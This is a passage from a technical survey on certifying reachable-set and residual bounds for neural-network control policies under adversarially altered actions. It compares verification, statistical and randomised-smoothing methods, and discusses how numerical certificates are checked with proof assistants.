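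These methods need more computation as the network grows. For n states, m actions and N neurons, the matrix above has n + N + m rows, which is 40 for the five-state platoon with a 32-neuron policy and about 300 for a policy with three layers of 96 neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* lists semidefinite programming among the approaches that typically scale poorly, partly because they make little use of graphics processors.

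### Linear bound propagation

The verifier in that tutorial, α,β-CROWN, bounds each activation between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, its output lies below the line (z + 1)/2 and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier works back through the layers from the network's output, replacing each activation with its upper or lower line depending on the sign of the activation's coefficient. This produces two linear functions of the input that enclose the policy for every state in a box.

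With α = ½, the two lines in the example are 0.5 apart. If the range of z shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5, the gap halves, and if z cannot change sign, the gap disappears. When a bound is too loose to decide a question, the verifier therefore splits the box and tries again on each part, a procedure called branch and bound. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

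The enclosure gives a fixed limit on r instead of one proportional to e. In the one-state example, suppose the verifier shows that |r| ≤ 0.1 in the relevant region. Treating the remainder as a second adversarial perturbation gives a combined perturbation of at most 0.3 and a bound of 0.75. This is easy to compute, but without any attack the method still allows a residual of 0.25 when the true residual is zero, because it doesn't use the fact that r vanishes when e does.

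It is better to have the verifier bound π(x̄ + e) − π(x̄) as one function of x̄ and e, so that the parts common to both terms can cancel. The tutorial does this for the difference f(x + δ) − f(x) between two successor states. It also gives a theorem for systems under bounded disturbances. The proof uses the same induction as for the linear LMI, but V and the plant may be any functions the verifier supports. The theorem also covers an adversary who perturbs the action, if the perturbation is treated as the disturbance.

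For the residual, an engineer could ask the verifier to prove directly that at least one of these holds at every point of a box of x̄, e and a:

V(e) > 1, or aᵀS⁻¹a > 1, or V(e⁺) ≤ 1.

This is the definition of an invariant ellipsoid, without multipliers or the looseness they can add. The first two alternatives are needed because the verifier accepts only boxes as input sets, while the ellipsoid and the action region are curved. The tutorial warns that requiring the conclusion to hold over the whole box often fails even when a valid certificate exists.

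The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the platoon's five states and three actions, x̄, e and a have thirteen entries, so splitting every axis once gives 8,192 boxes and splitting twice gives 67 million. The verifier avoids much of this work by splitting only boxes it cannot yet decide. It also searches for counterexamples with gradient descent first, which often disproves a false claim quickly. If the time limit runs out before it finds a proof or a counterexample, the result is "unknown" and the engineer has no certificate.

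### An early certified loop

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, were among the first to put a network verifier inside a feedback loop. Their adversary acts at every step, indefinitely. They write the policy as π(y) = K₀y + π₀(y), where y is the measurement. They set K₀ to either the policy's slope at the origin or the average of the slopes of the verifier's upper and lower bounds. K₀ must stabilise the plant, and they treat the output of π₀ as a bounded but otherwise unknown input.

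Their algorithm resolves the circular assumption by iterating. It starts with a region of size zero, uses the verifier to bound the size of π₀ there, and computes how far the measurement can then move. If the result does not fit inside the region, the algorithm enlarges the result slightly, takes it as the new region, and repeats the calculation. In the one-state example with r = 0.1e², the successive limits would be 0.5, 0.563, 0.579 and 0.584, approaching the exact 0.586. The algorithm stops with a certificate when the limits settle, or without one when they exceed a maximum set by the user. Its bounds are boxes rather than ellipsoids, and they apply to the state rather than the residual.

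The main experiment used a cart that balances a pole, with a small ReLU policy of 16 neurons per hidden layer and a linearised model of the plant. The adversary falsified the measured angle of the pole, not the action. A method based on a Lipschitz constant could certify errors of at most 0.014 degrees, however far the user allowed the pole to deviate. When the user allowed a deviation of 0.7 degrees, Wang and colleagues could certify errors of about 0.074 degrees, 5.3 times as large.

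The comparison gave the older method an unfair advantage. Wang and colleagues knew of no tight way to compute the Lipschitz constant of π₀, so they estimated it from samples, which gives too small a value. The older method's 0.014 degrees is therefore not a guarantee, and a proper constant would have widened the gap between the two methods. Wang and colleagues' method also worked on a policy with outputs rounded to discrete levels, which has no Lipschitz constant.

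They also derived an attack from the linear part of the loop, choosing the signs of the errors so that their effects add up. With measurement errors of up to 0.07 degrees, this attack moved the pole by 0.44 degrees, while a million steps of random errors of the same size never moved it by more than 0.073 degrees. The attack excites the loop's resonance, which random errors are very unlikely to do for long.

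The paper's equations let a perturbation enter the state directly as well as the measurement. Altering the action is the special case where the perturbation enters the state through the input matrix B, so the certificate would apply there too, although the paper reports results only for false measurements.

### Nonlinear and learned plants

If the plant itself is nonlinear, the matrix M changes along the trajectory and linearising leaves an error. One way to avoid linearising is to look for contraction, which means that any two trajectories approach each other. Suppose that without an attack every step shrinks the distance √V between two states by at least a factor γ < 1. If the action perturbation adds Ba to the next state, the triangle inequality gives

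√V(e⁺) ≤ γ√V(e) + √(aᵀBᵀPBa).

If g is the largest value of the last term over the action region, √V cannot exceed g/(1 − γ). The α,β-CROWN tutorial shows how to verify contraction within a chosen region. The bound then holds if the attacked and unattacked trajectories both stay in that region, and the induction used for L can show that they do.

The other approach keeps the step-by-step ellipsoids and makes them larger by the amount that linearisation could miss. Koller and colleagues describe the plant as a known formula plus an unknown part, which they learn with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. They linearise the formula at the centre of the current ellipsoid. If l is the ellipsoid's longest half-axis, the prediction of each state is wrong by at most

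βσ + L₁l²/2 + L₂l,

where σ is the learned model's uncertainty at the centre, β is a confidence factor, L₁ limits the curvature of the known formula and L₂ limits the slope of the unknown part. These errors form a box. Koller and colleagues enclose the box in an ellipsoid and add it to the linear prediction with the usual sum formula.

The paper's printed formula for that enclosure is wrong. For a box with half-widths b in n dimensions, it gives the shape matrix √n·diag(b), but the resulting ellipsoid does not always contain the box. The correct matrix is n·diag(b²), which gives an ellipsoid that does.

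The l² term makes the error grow faster than the ellipsoid. In one dimension, with a linear factor of 0.8, L₁ = 0.1 and a constant error of 0.1 per step, the half-width s follows s⁺ = 0.8s + 0.05s² + 0.1. This is the same recursion as for the earlier policy with r = 0.1e², so the half-width settles at 0.586. If the constant error exceeds 0.2, the half-width grows without limit. Without feedback, the sets can quickly become too large to be useful, so Koller and colleagues include a gain that pulls each ellipsoid towards its centre.

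Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an ensemble of neural networks that each predict the next state and its noise. Its predictive safety filter, UPSi, checks the action that a learning agent proposes and changes it as little as possible so that all predicted states stay safe. At each step, UPSi applies the sum formula twice, first to combine the old ellipsoid with the process noise and then to add a ball whose radius bounds the linearisation error. Both sums use the value of the free parameter that minimises the trace.

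The ellipsoids are valid only where the ensemble predicts well, which UPSi estimates from how closely its networks agree. The filter therefore requires every predicted state and action to stay in a region of high agreement. The proof also assumes that the model's average prediction is exact in that region, its noise estimate is never too small, and the user knows the noise limit and the relevant Lipschitz constants. In a test on a four-state cart-pole system where these constants were known, the predicted ellipsoids contained all 100,000 simulated trajectories.

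In learning experiments on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a twelve-state drone, Frauenknecht and colleagues left out the linearisation error and the feedback gain, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. The filter still reduced safety violations compared with an earlier neural-network filter. This is evidence that the simplified filter is a useful heuristic, but the experiments did not test the certified version at that scale.

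All these ellipsoids surround a predicted path. To bound the residual, an engineer needs two ellipsoids around the same path, one for the attacked system and one for the unattacked system. In any direction, the residual is at most the sum of their extents.

### Tighter error bounds from network verifiers

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole state space makes the error term larger than necessary near any particular trajectory. *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (Fang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) computes local bounds instead. For a neural model of the plant, it takes the upper and lower linear bounds from CROWN, the bound-propagation method behind α,β-CROWN, and subtracts the model's linearisation from each. The differences are linear in the state, so their largest and smallest values over a box take little computation to find.

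For example, linearising max(0, x) at x = 0.5 gives x, and for x between −0.5 and 1.5 the error is between 0 and 0.5. The upper line 0.75x + 0.375 and the lower line x give exactly this range. Because the error is never negative, a set centred at zero would have to run from −0.5 to 0.5, twice as wide as necessary. Fang and colleagues keep the off-centre range. In their test with a neural model, forcing the sets to be centred at zero made them 25 per cent larger.

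They represent the reachable sets with zonotopes, whose sums can be computed exactly. On a satellite with seven states, their sets were on average 45 per cent smaller than those from an ellipsoidal version of the method, and they attribute the difference to the over-approximation of ellipsoid sums. The comparison directly measures how much ellipsoids enlarge the sets in one nonlinear problem, although the two versions may also differ in other details of the optimisation.

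Including the linearisation error made the satellite's sets only 4 per cent larger, but it made the sets 99 per cent larger for a learned model of a device that pushes a T-shaped object. When Fang and colleagues left the error out, simulated trajectories escaped from the sets, so the larger sets were necessary. Even these describe only the neural model, not the real object, because they do not include the model's prediction error.

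### Training for small reachable sets

Engineers can also train the network to be easier to bound. In the first one-state example, reducing L from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the bound from 1.0 to 0.67, with the plant and the action region unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained their robot-arm policy on a similar principle, penalizing the spread of possible actions.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, penalise the size of the reachable sets during training. Their software, DiffReach, computes these sets differentiably. The training loss is the ordinary prediction or tracking error plus a multiple of log(1 + v), where v is the sum of the widths of all reachable sets along a trajectory. The logarithm keeps a few very large sets from dominating the gradient.

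Early in training, the sets can be so large that their gradients are useless. Shen and Chou therefore start by predicting one step ahead and gradually lengthen the horizon, while reducing the initial uncertainty from a large value to the intended one. On pushing and quadrotor tasks with 1,000 random starting sets, networks trained this way performed slightly worse than ordinary ones but had much smaller certified sets.

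A certified set can shrink because the closed loop is less sensitive or because the network is easier for the bounding method to analyse. Shen and Chou also estimated the true sets by sampling, and the certified sets came much closer to these estimates after the special training. Part of the gain therefore comes from easier analysis, which improves the certificate even if the vehicle behaves no better.

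### Recent experiments and altered actions

DiffReach represents each set as a linear function of the initial uncertainty plus a small box of errors. When the controller is a network, linear bound propagation expresses the network's output in the same form, so the calculation preserves correlations between states and actions from one step to the next. The table compares DiffReach's results with those of Fang and colleagues. A sampled set can be smaller than the true set but not larger, so the ratios in the last column are upper limits on the true overestimate.

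| Source | System | Run time | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Satellite, 7 states | 15 ms per iteration | 20% smaller than with a global curvature bound |
| Fang and colleagues | Planar quadrotor, 6 states, 40 steps | 20 ms per iteration | 91% smaller area than with a contraction method |
| Fang and colleagues | 14 coupled quadrotors, 168 states, 25 steps | 88 ms per iteration for a 96-state version | All 100 simulated runs inside |
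| Shen and Chou | 6 coupled quadrotors, 72 states, 100 steps | 0.20 s | 1.37 times the sampled width in position |
| Shen and Chou | Arm with 10 joints, 40 states, 100 steps | 0.05 s | 1.75 and 1.96 times the sampled widths at the tip |
| Shen and Chou | The same arm, starting set split into 512 parts | 0.39 s | 1.53 and 1.44 times the sampled widths |

The number of states is a poor guide to how hard a system is to bound. The arm has fewer states than the swarm of six quadrotors but looser bounds, because its joints interact more strongly. Long horizons also make bounding harder. When Shen and Chou extended their tests of a neural quadrotor controller to five times the original horizon, 42 per cent of the trajectories ended with infinitely large sets. Splitting the initial uncertainty in roll, pitch and yaw reduced this to 24 per cent.

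None of these experiments lets an adversary alter the action. Fang and colleagues allow a new bounded disturbance of the state at every step, UPSi allows process noise, and the DiffReach tests allow only an uncertain initial state. But a guarantee against state disturbances also covers altered actions if the disturbance set contains every change in the state that an altered action can cause in one step.

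For the satellite, this condition holds for torque changes up to a certain size, because the disturbance and the control torques both act on the three rotation rates. With the stated inertias and a time step of one second, the disturbance set covers torque changes of up to 0.025, 0.010 and 0.005 about the three axes, in the model's units. An adversary who uses this whole range leaves no margin for ordinary disturbances. The guarantee does not cover tampering with one rotor of the planar quadrotor, because that also turns the vehicle, while the modeled disturbance acts only on the two velocities.

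The DiffReach results cover a single altered action. That action displaces the state, and if the displaced state lies in the initial set, the reachable sets contain every state that follows. If the adversary alters another action at the next step, this adds a displacement that those sets do not account for. To cover repeated attacks, the calculation would have to add the effect of the action region at every step. For a nonlinear plant, the bound on the linearisation error would also have to hold for the altered actions, not just those the policy chose.

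## What can be certified from samples alone?

Statistical methods can compute bounds from recordings of many runs of the system, even when an engineer has no trustworthy model of the plant and the policy is too large for the neural-network relaxations to bound. These bounds hold with a stated probability, because no finite number of runs can show that every permitted attack fails.

Recording the system under random attacks does not reveal the worst case, because random perturbations partly cancel. If the engineer draws each perturbation in the two-state example uniformly from the permitted range, the largest of 1,000 recorded values of e₁ is typically about 0.4, but a deliberate attack can push e₁ arbitrarily close to 1. Statistical methods therefore need a separate limit on what the adversary can do, and they differ mainly in where they apply that limit.

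### Fitting a set to recorded trajectories

The scenario approach treats every recorded trajectory as a constraint in an optimisation problem. Pantazis and Chong (2026), in *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, use it to fit one set to the states at each time step. The engineer records N independent trajectories and chooses a type of set, such as an ellipsoid. The optimiser then looks for small sets that contain the recordings. Some trajectories may lie partly outside, but each unit by which they stick out adds a penalty ρ to the objective. In the easiest version to solve, the engineer fixes each ellipsoid's shape and the optimiser chooses only its centre and scale.

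The next step is to count the number s of trajectories that leave the sets at some time step or touch a boundary. A polynomial equation in N, s and a chosen error level β then gives lower and upper limits on the probability that a new trajectory leaves the sets at some time step. These limits hold with confidence at least 1 − β over the draw of the recordings.

For example, if 20 of 1,000 trajectories leave or touch the sets and β is 0.001, the equation gives limits of about 0.7 and 4.5 per cent. If 10 of 500 do, the upper limit is about 5.9 per cent. The theorem needs no model of the plant or policy, but the recordings and the new trajectory must be independent draws from the same distribution.

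Pantazis and Chong then let an adversary displace each trajectory by a distance of up to R. The optimiser also fits the sets to the displaced copies, and s is now the number of trajectories that some permitted displacement could push onto or over a boundary. The limits now apply to the probability that some displacement within R could push a new trajectory out of the sets.

The experiments used a simulated nonlinear system with two states over 25 steps, with 500 and 1,000 trajectories and displacements of up to 0.03 in each state. For balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes, the share of new trajectories that could be pushed out of the set was always below the upper limit. Raising ρ made the sets larger and reduced this share. Zonotopes fitted the data more tightly than ellipsoids but needed more trajectories for the same guarantee.

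The displacement acts on the recorded states, whereas an altered action also changes every later state. To cover altered actions, R must be at least the largest residual they can cause. For the one-dimensional plant with closed-loop factor 0.5 and perturbations of up to 1, this means R = 2. The engineer can't learn that number from recordings of normal operation. Those samples account for noise and varying starting points, but the engineer needs a separate bound on the effect of the attack.

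A second theorem covers a change in the distribution after the recordings. If the new distribution is within a Wasserstein distance μ of the old one, the upper limit rises by μ/R, where R is the displacement the sets already allow for. In the paper's test, μ was 0.0243. With the first experiment's R of 0.03, the added term would be 0.81, which would leave almost nothing of the guarantee. The theorem is useful only when μ is much smaller than R.

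### Calibrating a radius

Conformal prediction gives each run a single score, such as the largest distance between the true state and a prediction. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule for bounding a new run's score. The bound is the kth smallest score among n runs not used to fit the prediction, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. The new run's score is at most this bound with probability at least 1 − α.

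The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint distribution, its score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks. With 20 runs and α = 0.1, the radius is the 19th smallest score, and the new score is within it with probability at least 19/21, or 90.5 per cent. Unlike the Gaussian and Chebyshev radii for the action, this radius requires no knowledge of the distribution's shape or variance. The same rule gives Huang and colleagues' radius for the robot arm, which is the second largest of 200 values.

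Measuring the distance with a matrix P turns the radius into an ellipsoid. D'Silva and Tsukamoto (2026), in *Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems*, do this for a learned controller that follows a reference trajectory. They learn P so that the distance to the reference should shrink by a factor γ at every step. Each run's score adds up the noise and any failures to shrink, weighted by powers of γ. If C is the calibrated score, then with the chosen probability the state at a given step lies in an ellipsoid around the reference with shape matrix C²P⁻¹.

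The printed formula puts the weights in reverse order. The effect of a disturbance fades with time, so the latest one should have weight 1 and the oldest the smallest weight. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the only disturbance has size 1 and arrives at the second of two steps. The distance can then be 1 while the score is only 0.5. Correcting the order repairs the proof. The error probably had little effect on the experiments, because independent noise has the same distribution in either order.

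In a simulation of a car with four states, D'Silva and Tsukamoto calibrated the ellipsoid with 20 noise sequences and allowed a 10 per cent chance of leaving the safe region at each step. Over 200 test runs, the highest failure rate at any step was 0 per cent for uniform noise and 1.5 per cent for a mixture of Gaussians. The corresponding rates for a method that linearised the plant and assumed Gaussian noise were 10 and 20.5 per cent. They also flew a small drone among obstacles 15 times, and it stayed inside the ellipsoids every time. This is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 18 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

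These guarantees apply only to each step separately, whereas those of Pantazis and Chong apply to the whole trajectory. They also hold only on average over the calibration data. With 20 runs, there is a 7 per cent chance that the radius covers less than 80 per cent of future runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also give a stricter rule, which lets an engineer be 95 per cent confident that the radius from a particular calibration covers at least 90 per cent of future runs, but it needs at least 150 runs.

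### Why an adversary breaks the coverage

The rank argument fails as soon as someone can choose the new run. Suppose that 95 per cent of scores are below 0.5 in normal operation, and an adversary then becomes able to add up to 1 to each action of the one-dimensional plant. The adversary can drive the state about 2 from its normal course in every run by always pushing the same way, which reduces coverage from 95 per cent to zero. Calibrating on attacked runs does not solve this, because the adversary can attack mildly during calibration and harder afterwards.

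Even without an adversary, using the calibrated radius can change the system's behaviour enough to make the radius invalid. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give an example in which the true plant is ẋ = −(1 + x)u, the model is ẋ = u, and the system is safe while x ≥ 0. The calibration policy always applies u = −0.3, which raises x and so keeps the system safe. From two seconds of data, the 90 per cent bound on the model's error is 1.34. A safety controller that allows for this error applies a large positive u, because the model predicts that this will raise x. In the true plant it lowers x, so every run becomes unsafe, and the model error exceeds 1.34 each time.

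*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, shows the effect in a simulation of a car and a pedestrian. The car keeps a calibrated distance from the pedestrian's predicted path, and the planner recalibrates that distance after every 1,000 runs. With plain recalibration, the share of pedestrian paths that stayed within that distance of the prediction fell from the 90 per cent target to nearly zero in the early rounds. A smaller distance let the car drive closer, and the pedestrian then moved aside further than in the calibration runs.

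### Enlarging the radius

Adversarially robust conformal prediction adds a margin to the calibrated radius q. If the permitted changes can raise the score of any run by at most M, then every run with an unaltered score within q has an altered score within q + M. The radius q + M therefore covers altered runs with at least the probability that q covers unaltered ones, even if the adversary sees all the noise in advance.

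For altered actions, M can come from an ellipsoidal bound. If the score measures distance with the matrix P, and a certificate shows that eᵀPe ≤ 1 for every reachable residual e, the triangle inequality gives M = 1. The calibrated radius then covers noise and prediction errors, while the certificate covers the attack. The certificate still requires a model of how actions affect the state.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a weaker kind of model in both papers. They assume Lipschitz constants for the plant's response to its state and input, and derive from them a factor that converts the largest change in any action into a bound on the change in the trajectory. An adversary who alters each action by at most ε therefore has the same effect on the margin as a policy update that changes the actions by ε. The factor can grow exponentially with the length of the run, as the residual did in the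 earlier example of replaced actions. Like the policy's remainder, the constants leave out direction, so the margin can be very loose even when feedback would correct most of the deviation.

The size of a policy update depends on the new radius, which in turn depends on the size of the update. In the car example, let κ limit how much the score can rise per unit change in the radius. The new radius r⁺ must satisfy r⁺ ≥ q + κ|r⁺ − r|. If κ is below 1 and q is below the old radius r, the smallest solution is

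r⁺ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With this rule, the car's radius shrank to about 0.78 and coverage stayed at the target. A second simulation, with κ = 0.6, had one drone fly among five others. The starting radius was 8 metres and the first calibrated value was 1.31 metres, so the next radius was (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres. After five updates the radius was about 1 metre. All the methods avoided collisions, including plain recalibration, probably because the other drones had also been trained to avoid them.

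The drone experiment also calibrated a separate radius for each of the five neighbours and used the largest. The paper treats this as a joint guarantee, but five separate 90 per cent guarantees ensure only a 50 per cent chance that all five hold together. Scoring each run by its largest distance over all neighbours would give the intended 90 per cent.

### Adding noise to the policy

Randomised smoothing avoids estimating the plant's sensitivity. The engineer adds Gaussian noise to the policy's input or output, and the noise itself limits how much a small perturbation can change the probability of any outcome. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Suppose the noisy policy succeeds with probability p without an attack. If the adversary's perturbations ε₁, ε₂, … satisfy

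√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

the policy still succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.95, this gives 74 per cent when B = σ and 36 per cent when B = 2σ.

The formula comes from shifting a single Gaussian variable by B. Among all events with probability p before the shift, the event that the variable lies below a threshold loses the most probability, and its new probability is the value above. In a feedback loop, the adversary can choose each perturbation after seeing the effects of earlier noise, so the perturbed noise over the whole run need not be Gaussian. Kumar and colleagues prove that even then, no adaptive strategy can lower the success probability below the level reached by using the whole budget on one coordinate at the first step.

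The experiments estimated p from 10,000 episodes in each of four simulated tasks. In a cart-pole task and a one-point version of the video game Pong, the average reward certified for any attack within the budget exceeded the reward an undefended policy achieved under an actual attack. The certificates did not scale well to full games of Pong. They concern observations and rewards, so they would apply to altered actions only if the noise were added to the actions instead.

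### An ellipsoid of attacks

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, add noise to the action. At step t the controller proposes an action, which the adversary may shift by Δₜ. The system then draws one or more noisy actions around the shifted proposal and executes the first that passes a fixed safety check. If none passes, it tries a fixed list of fallback actions, and if those fail too, it stops.

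The engineer has to decide what counts as a safe run before collecting data. From runs without an attack, the engineer calculates a lower confidence bound p on the probability of a safe run, and then chooses the probability q that must remain under attack. If p is at least q, the certificate covers every attack whose shifts satisfy

κ₀‖Δ₀‖²/σ₀² + κ₁‖Δ₁‖²/σ₁² + … ≤ (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))².

κₜ is 1 for a single noisy action and larger for several, because each includes the same shift. The adversary may react to earlier events, but every sequence of shifts it could produce must satisfy the inequality.

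The certified set is an ellipsoid in which each point is a whole sequence of perturbations, not a state. For two steps with one actuator, σ₀ = 0.2, σ₁ = 0.1, κ = 1, p = 0.95 and q = 0.5, it is an ellipse with half-axes of 0.33 and 0.16. It contains the attack (0.2, 0.1) but not (0.3, 0.1). The plant's dynamics affect the ellipse only through p, so it doesn't show where either attack would move the state. If the plant were linear and known, and it received every noisy action unfiltered, the result for energy-limited attacks would convert this set into an exact ellipsoid of residuals. This conversion isn't possible without a model, but the engineer can define a safe run as one that stays in a chosen region.

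Khilji and colleagues tested three learned controllers in a simulated navigation task with two action coordinates and up to 500 steps, so the full sequence of shifts has up to 1,000 entries. A run counted as safe if it incurred no safety cost before reaching the goal or running out of time. Each controller ran from 256 fixed starting configurations, once with a single noisy action per step and once with four.

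| Controller, single noisy action | Safe runs out of 256 | Lower bound on safe probability | Total budget that keeps it at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 211 | 69.4% | 0.099 |
| 2 | 187 | 60.0% | 0.050 |
| 3 | 205 | 67.0% | 0.086 |

The budgets are small, since 0.099 spread evenly over 500 steps allows a shift of about 0.0044 per step, or 2 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. The action regions in earlier sections let the adversary use the full perturbation at every step, so their total budget grows with the square root of the number of steps. The results also apply only to the 256 chosen starts, and most of the safe runs ended without reaching the goal.

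The certificate also requires the adversary to commit to the shift before the system draws the noise. An adversary that can alter the final command on its way to the actuator could cancel the noise, and the certificate would not apply. A trusted component therefore has to act between the adversary and the plant, as with a gate that enforces an action region.

Runs that the safety check stops must also be counted. Much of the paper concerns the mistake of calculating p only from samples that pass a filter. In one example with σ = 1, the filter keeps values below −1 or above 1, and the decision is whichever side is more common. At a centre of −0.1, 57.6 per cent of the retained values are on the left. The smoothing formula turns this figure into a safe radius of 0.19, but the decision changes at a distance of 0.1. Using the probability that a value is both retained and on a given side gives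 the correct radius.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Attacks and runs covered | What the engineer must know | Runs used in the experiments | Policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant ellipsoid | Every permitted perturbation in every run, for all time | A model of the loop and a hard limit on a | None | Deployed policy |
| Scenario sets with radius R | Every displacement up to R, in most runs | R, and that runs share one distribution | 500 or 1,000 | Deployed policy |
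| Plain conformal prediction | Most runs, without an adversary | That runs are exchangeable | 20 | Deployed policy |
| Robust conformal prediction | Every change that raises the score by at most M, in most runs | M, and that unaltered runs are exchangeable | 200 or 1,000 per update | Deployed policy |
| Randomised smoothing | A minimum probability of a safe run for every attack within a total budget | The noise distribution, and that noise enters after the attack | 256 or 10,000 | Policy with added noise |

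Scenario sets and robust conformal prediction guarantee that in most runs no permitted change to the actions succeeds, even if the adversary knows the noise of the whole run in advance. Smoothing guarantees that any one strategy fails with at least a given probability, provided the adversary cannot foresee the noise. The smoothing guarantee still allows for a different attack that would succeed in each run.

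More samples help only up to a point. For conformal prediction, 99 runs are enough for a 99 per cent radius, whatever the number of states, but more runs do not reduce M. For smoothing, even 256 safe runs out of 256 would certify a budget of at most 1.93σ at 99.9 per cent confidence and q = 0.5, and 10,000 out of 10,000 would raise this only to 3.20σ. A larger budget therefore needs more noise, which usually makes the controller less accurate. Smoothing gives no guarantee for the original policy without noise, so the engineer has to use the noisy one in normal operation as well as under attack.

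All the statistical guarantees cover runs of limited length. The chance that a guarantee fails accumulates over repeated runs, just as the chance that a confidence region misses the action accumulates over steps.

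## How can a bound be checked for validity and tightness?

An ellipsoidal bound is invalid if it leaves out any residual that an adversary can reach, and too loose if it contains so many unreachable residuals that a safe design appears unsafe. An enormous ellipsoid is valid but too loose to be useful, so engineers have to check validity and tightness separately.

### Why a solver's answer needs repair

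Solvers for linear matrix inequalities use floating-point arithmetic and stop when the constraints hold approximately. Martin-Dorel and Roux (2017), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, put the typical error at about 10⁻⁸. Even an error this small matters because minimising the ellipsoid pushes it to the limit of what the inequality allows. At that limit, the matrix that should be positive semidefinite has a zero eigenvalue, which a tiny change can make negative.

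The two-state example shows the problem on a larger scale. At λ = 0.9, the exact shape matrix has diagonal entries 1 and 9/65 and off-diagonal entries 0.2. Let

R = Q − MQMᵀ/λ − BSBᵀ/(1 − λ),

which has to be positive semidefinite. For the exact Q, R is zero. If an engineer rounds 9/65 = 0.13846… down to 0.138, the lower right entry of R becomes −0.00033 and the certificate fails. No other λ can rescue it, because only λ = 0.9 allows a half-width as small as 1 in e₁.

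The remedy is to require slightly more than necessary, with R = 0.001·I instead of R = 0. This gives diagonal entries of 1.01 and about 0.1398, and the engineer can round the second up to 0.14. After rounding, R is exactly diagonal with entries 1/1000 and 1/900. Both are positive, so the rounded matrix is a valid certificate that anyone can check by hand. The margin and the rounding widen the ellipse by about half a per cent in each state.

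Roux (2025) calls this step padding in *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications* and notes that the check often fails without it. The amount of padding can be chosen in advance from the solver's stopping tolerance. As a reason to check published results, Roux cites a degree-six polynomial that one paper wrongly offered as an invariant of a short two-variable program.

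Larger matrices need a systematic test. *Abstract Interpretation with Higher-Dimensional Ellipsoids and Conic Extrapolation* (2015) replaces every number with an interval that contains its true value and factorises the matrix as LDLᵀ, where L is lower triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is diagonal. If every interval on D's diagonal lies above zero, the matrix is positive definite. The test can't confirm a matrix with a zero eigenvalue, so the method enlarges the ellipsoid by a factor slightly above 1.

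Enlarging Q alone would not be enough in the two-state example. Multiplying the exact Q by 1 + ε changes R from zero to εBSBᵀ/(1 − λ), which still has a zero eigenvalue because the single actuator pushes the state in only one direction. Padding with a multiple of I adds a margin in every direction.

Exact fractions avoid rounding errors, but their denominators can grow so large that the calculation becomes impractical. Martin-Dorel and Roux instead use floating-point numbers and account for the errors. If no entry of a symmetric matrix with s rows is wrong by more than δ, no eigenvalue is wrong by more than sδ. The exact matrix is therefore positive definite if the computed matrix is still positive definite after subtracting sδ from each diagonal entry.

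They test this with a Cholesky factorisation, which in exact arithmetic succeeds only if the matrix is positive semidefinite. The factorisation also introduces rounding errors, so they subtract a second small number, given by a theorem of Rump. For 1,000 rows and entries of ordinary size, the first correction is about 10⁻⁵ and the second at most 10⁻¹⁰. The whole test takes on the order of s³ operations. Martin-Dorel and Roux proved it correct in the proof assistant Coq, which accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from fixed logical rules.

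### Machine-checked proofs of reachable sets

Proof assistants can also check whole reachability calculations. Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates*, do this for zonotopes, which are sums of line segments. A zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G contains all points c + Gξ for which every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. To prove that it lies inside another zonotope with centre b and generators H, one looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β with

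HΓ = G and Hβ = c − b,

such that the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. Every point c + Gξ then equals b + H(β + Γξ), and the entries of β + Γξ lie between −1 and 1.

A numerical solver finds Γ quickly but only approximately, so Hellwig and colleagues prove a version that tolerates a small error in HΓ = G if the row sums stay far enough below 1. The ellipsoid check uses a similar margin. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, then has to check only a few matrix products.

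The two case studies, a mass pushed by a force and a jet engine, do not give a complete proof. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containment by eye and note that their theorem could supply the formal proof. The certified model also seems to leave out the disturbances. In the first case study, the disturbances can move the mass by about 0.01 metres in one sampling period, but the certified error after that period is only about 10⁻⁷ metres. Altered actions would enter the equations in the same way as disturbances, so a proof about attacks would have to include terms for them.

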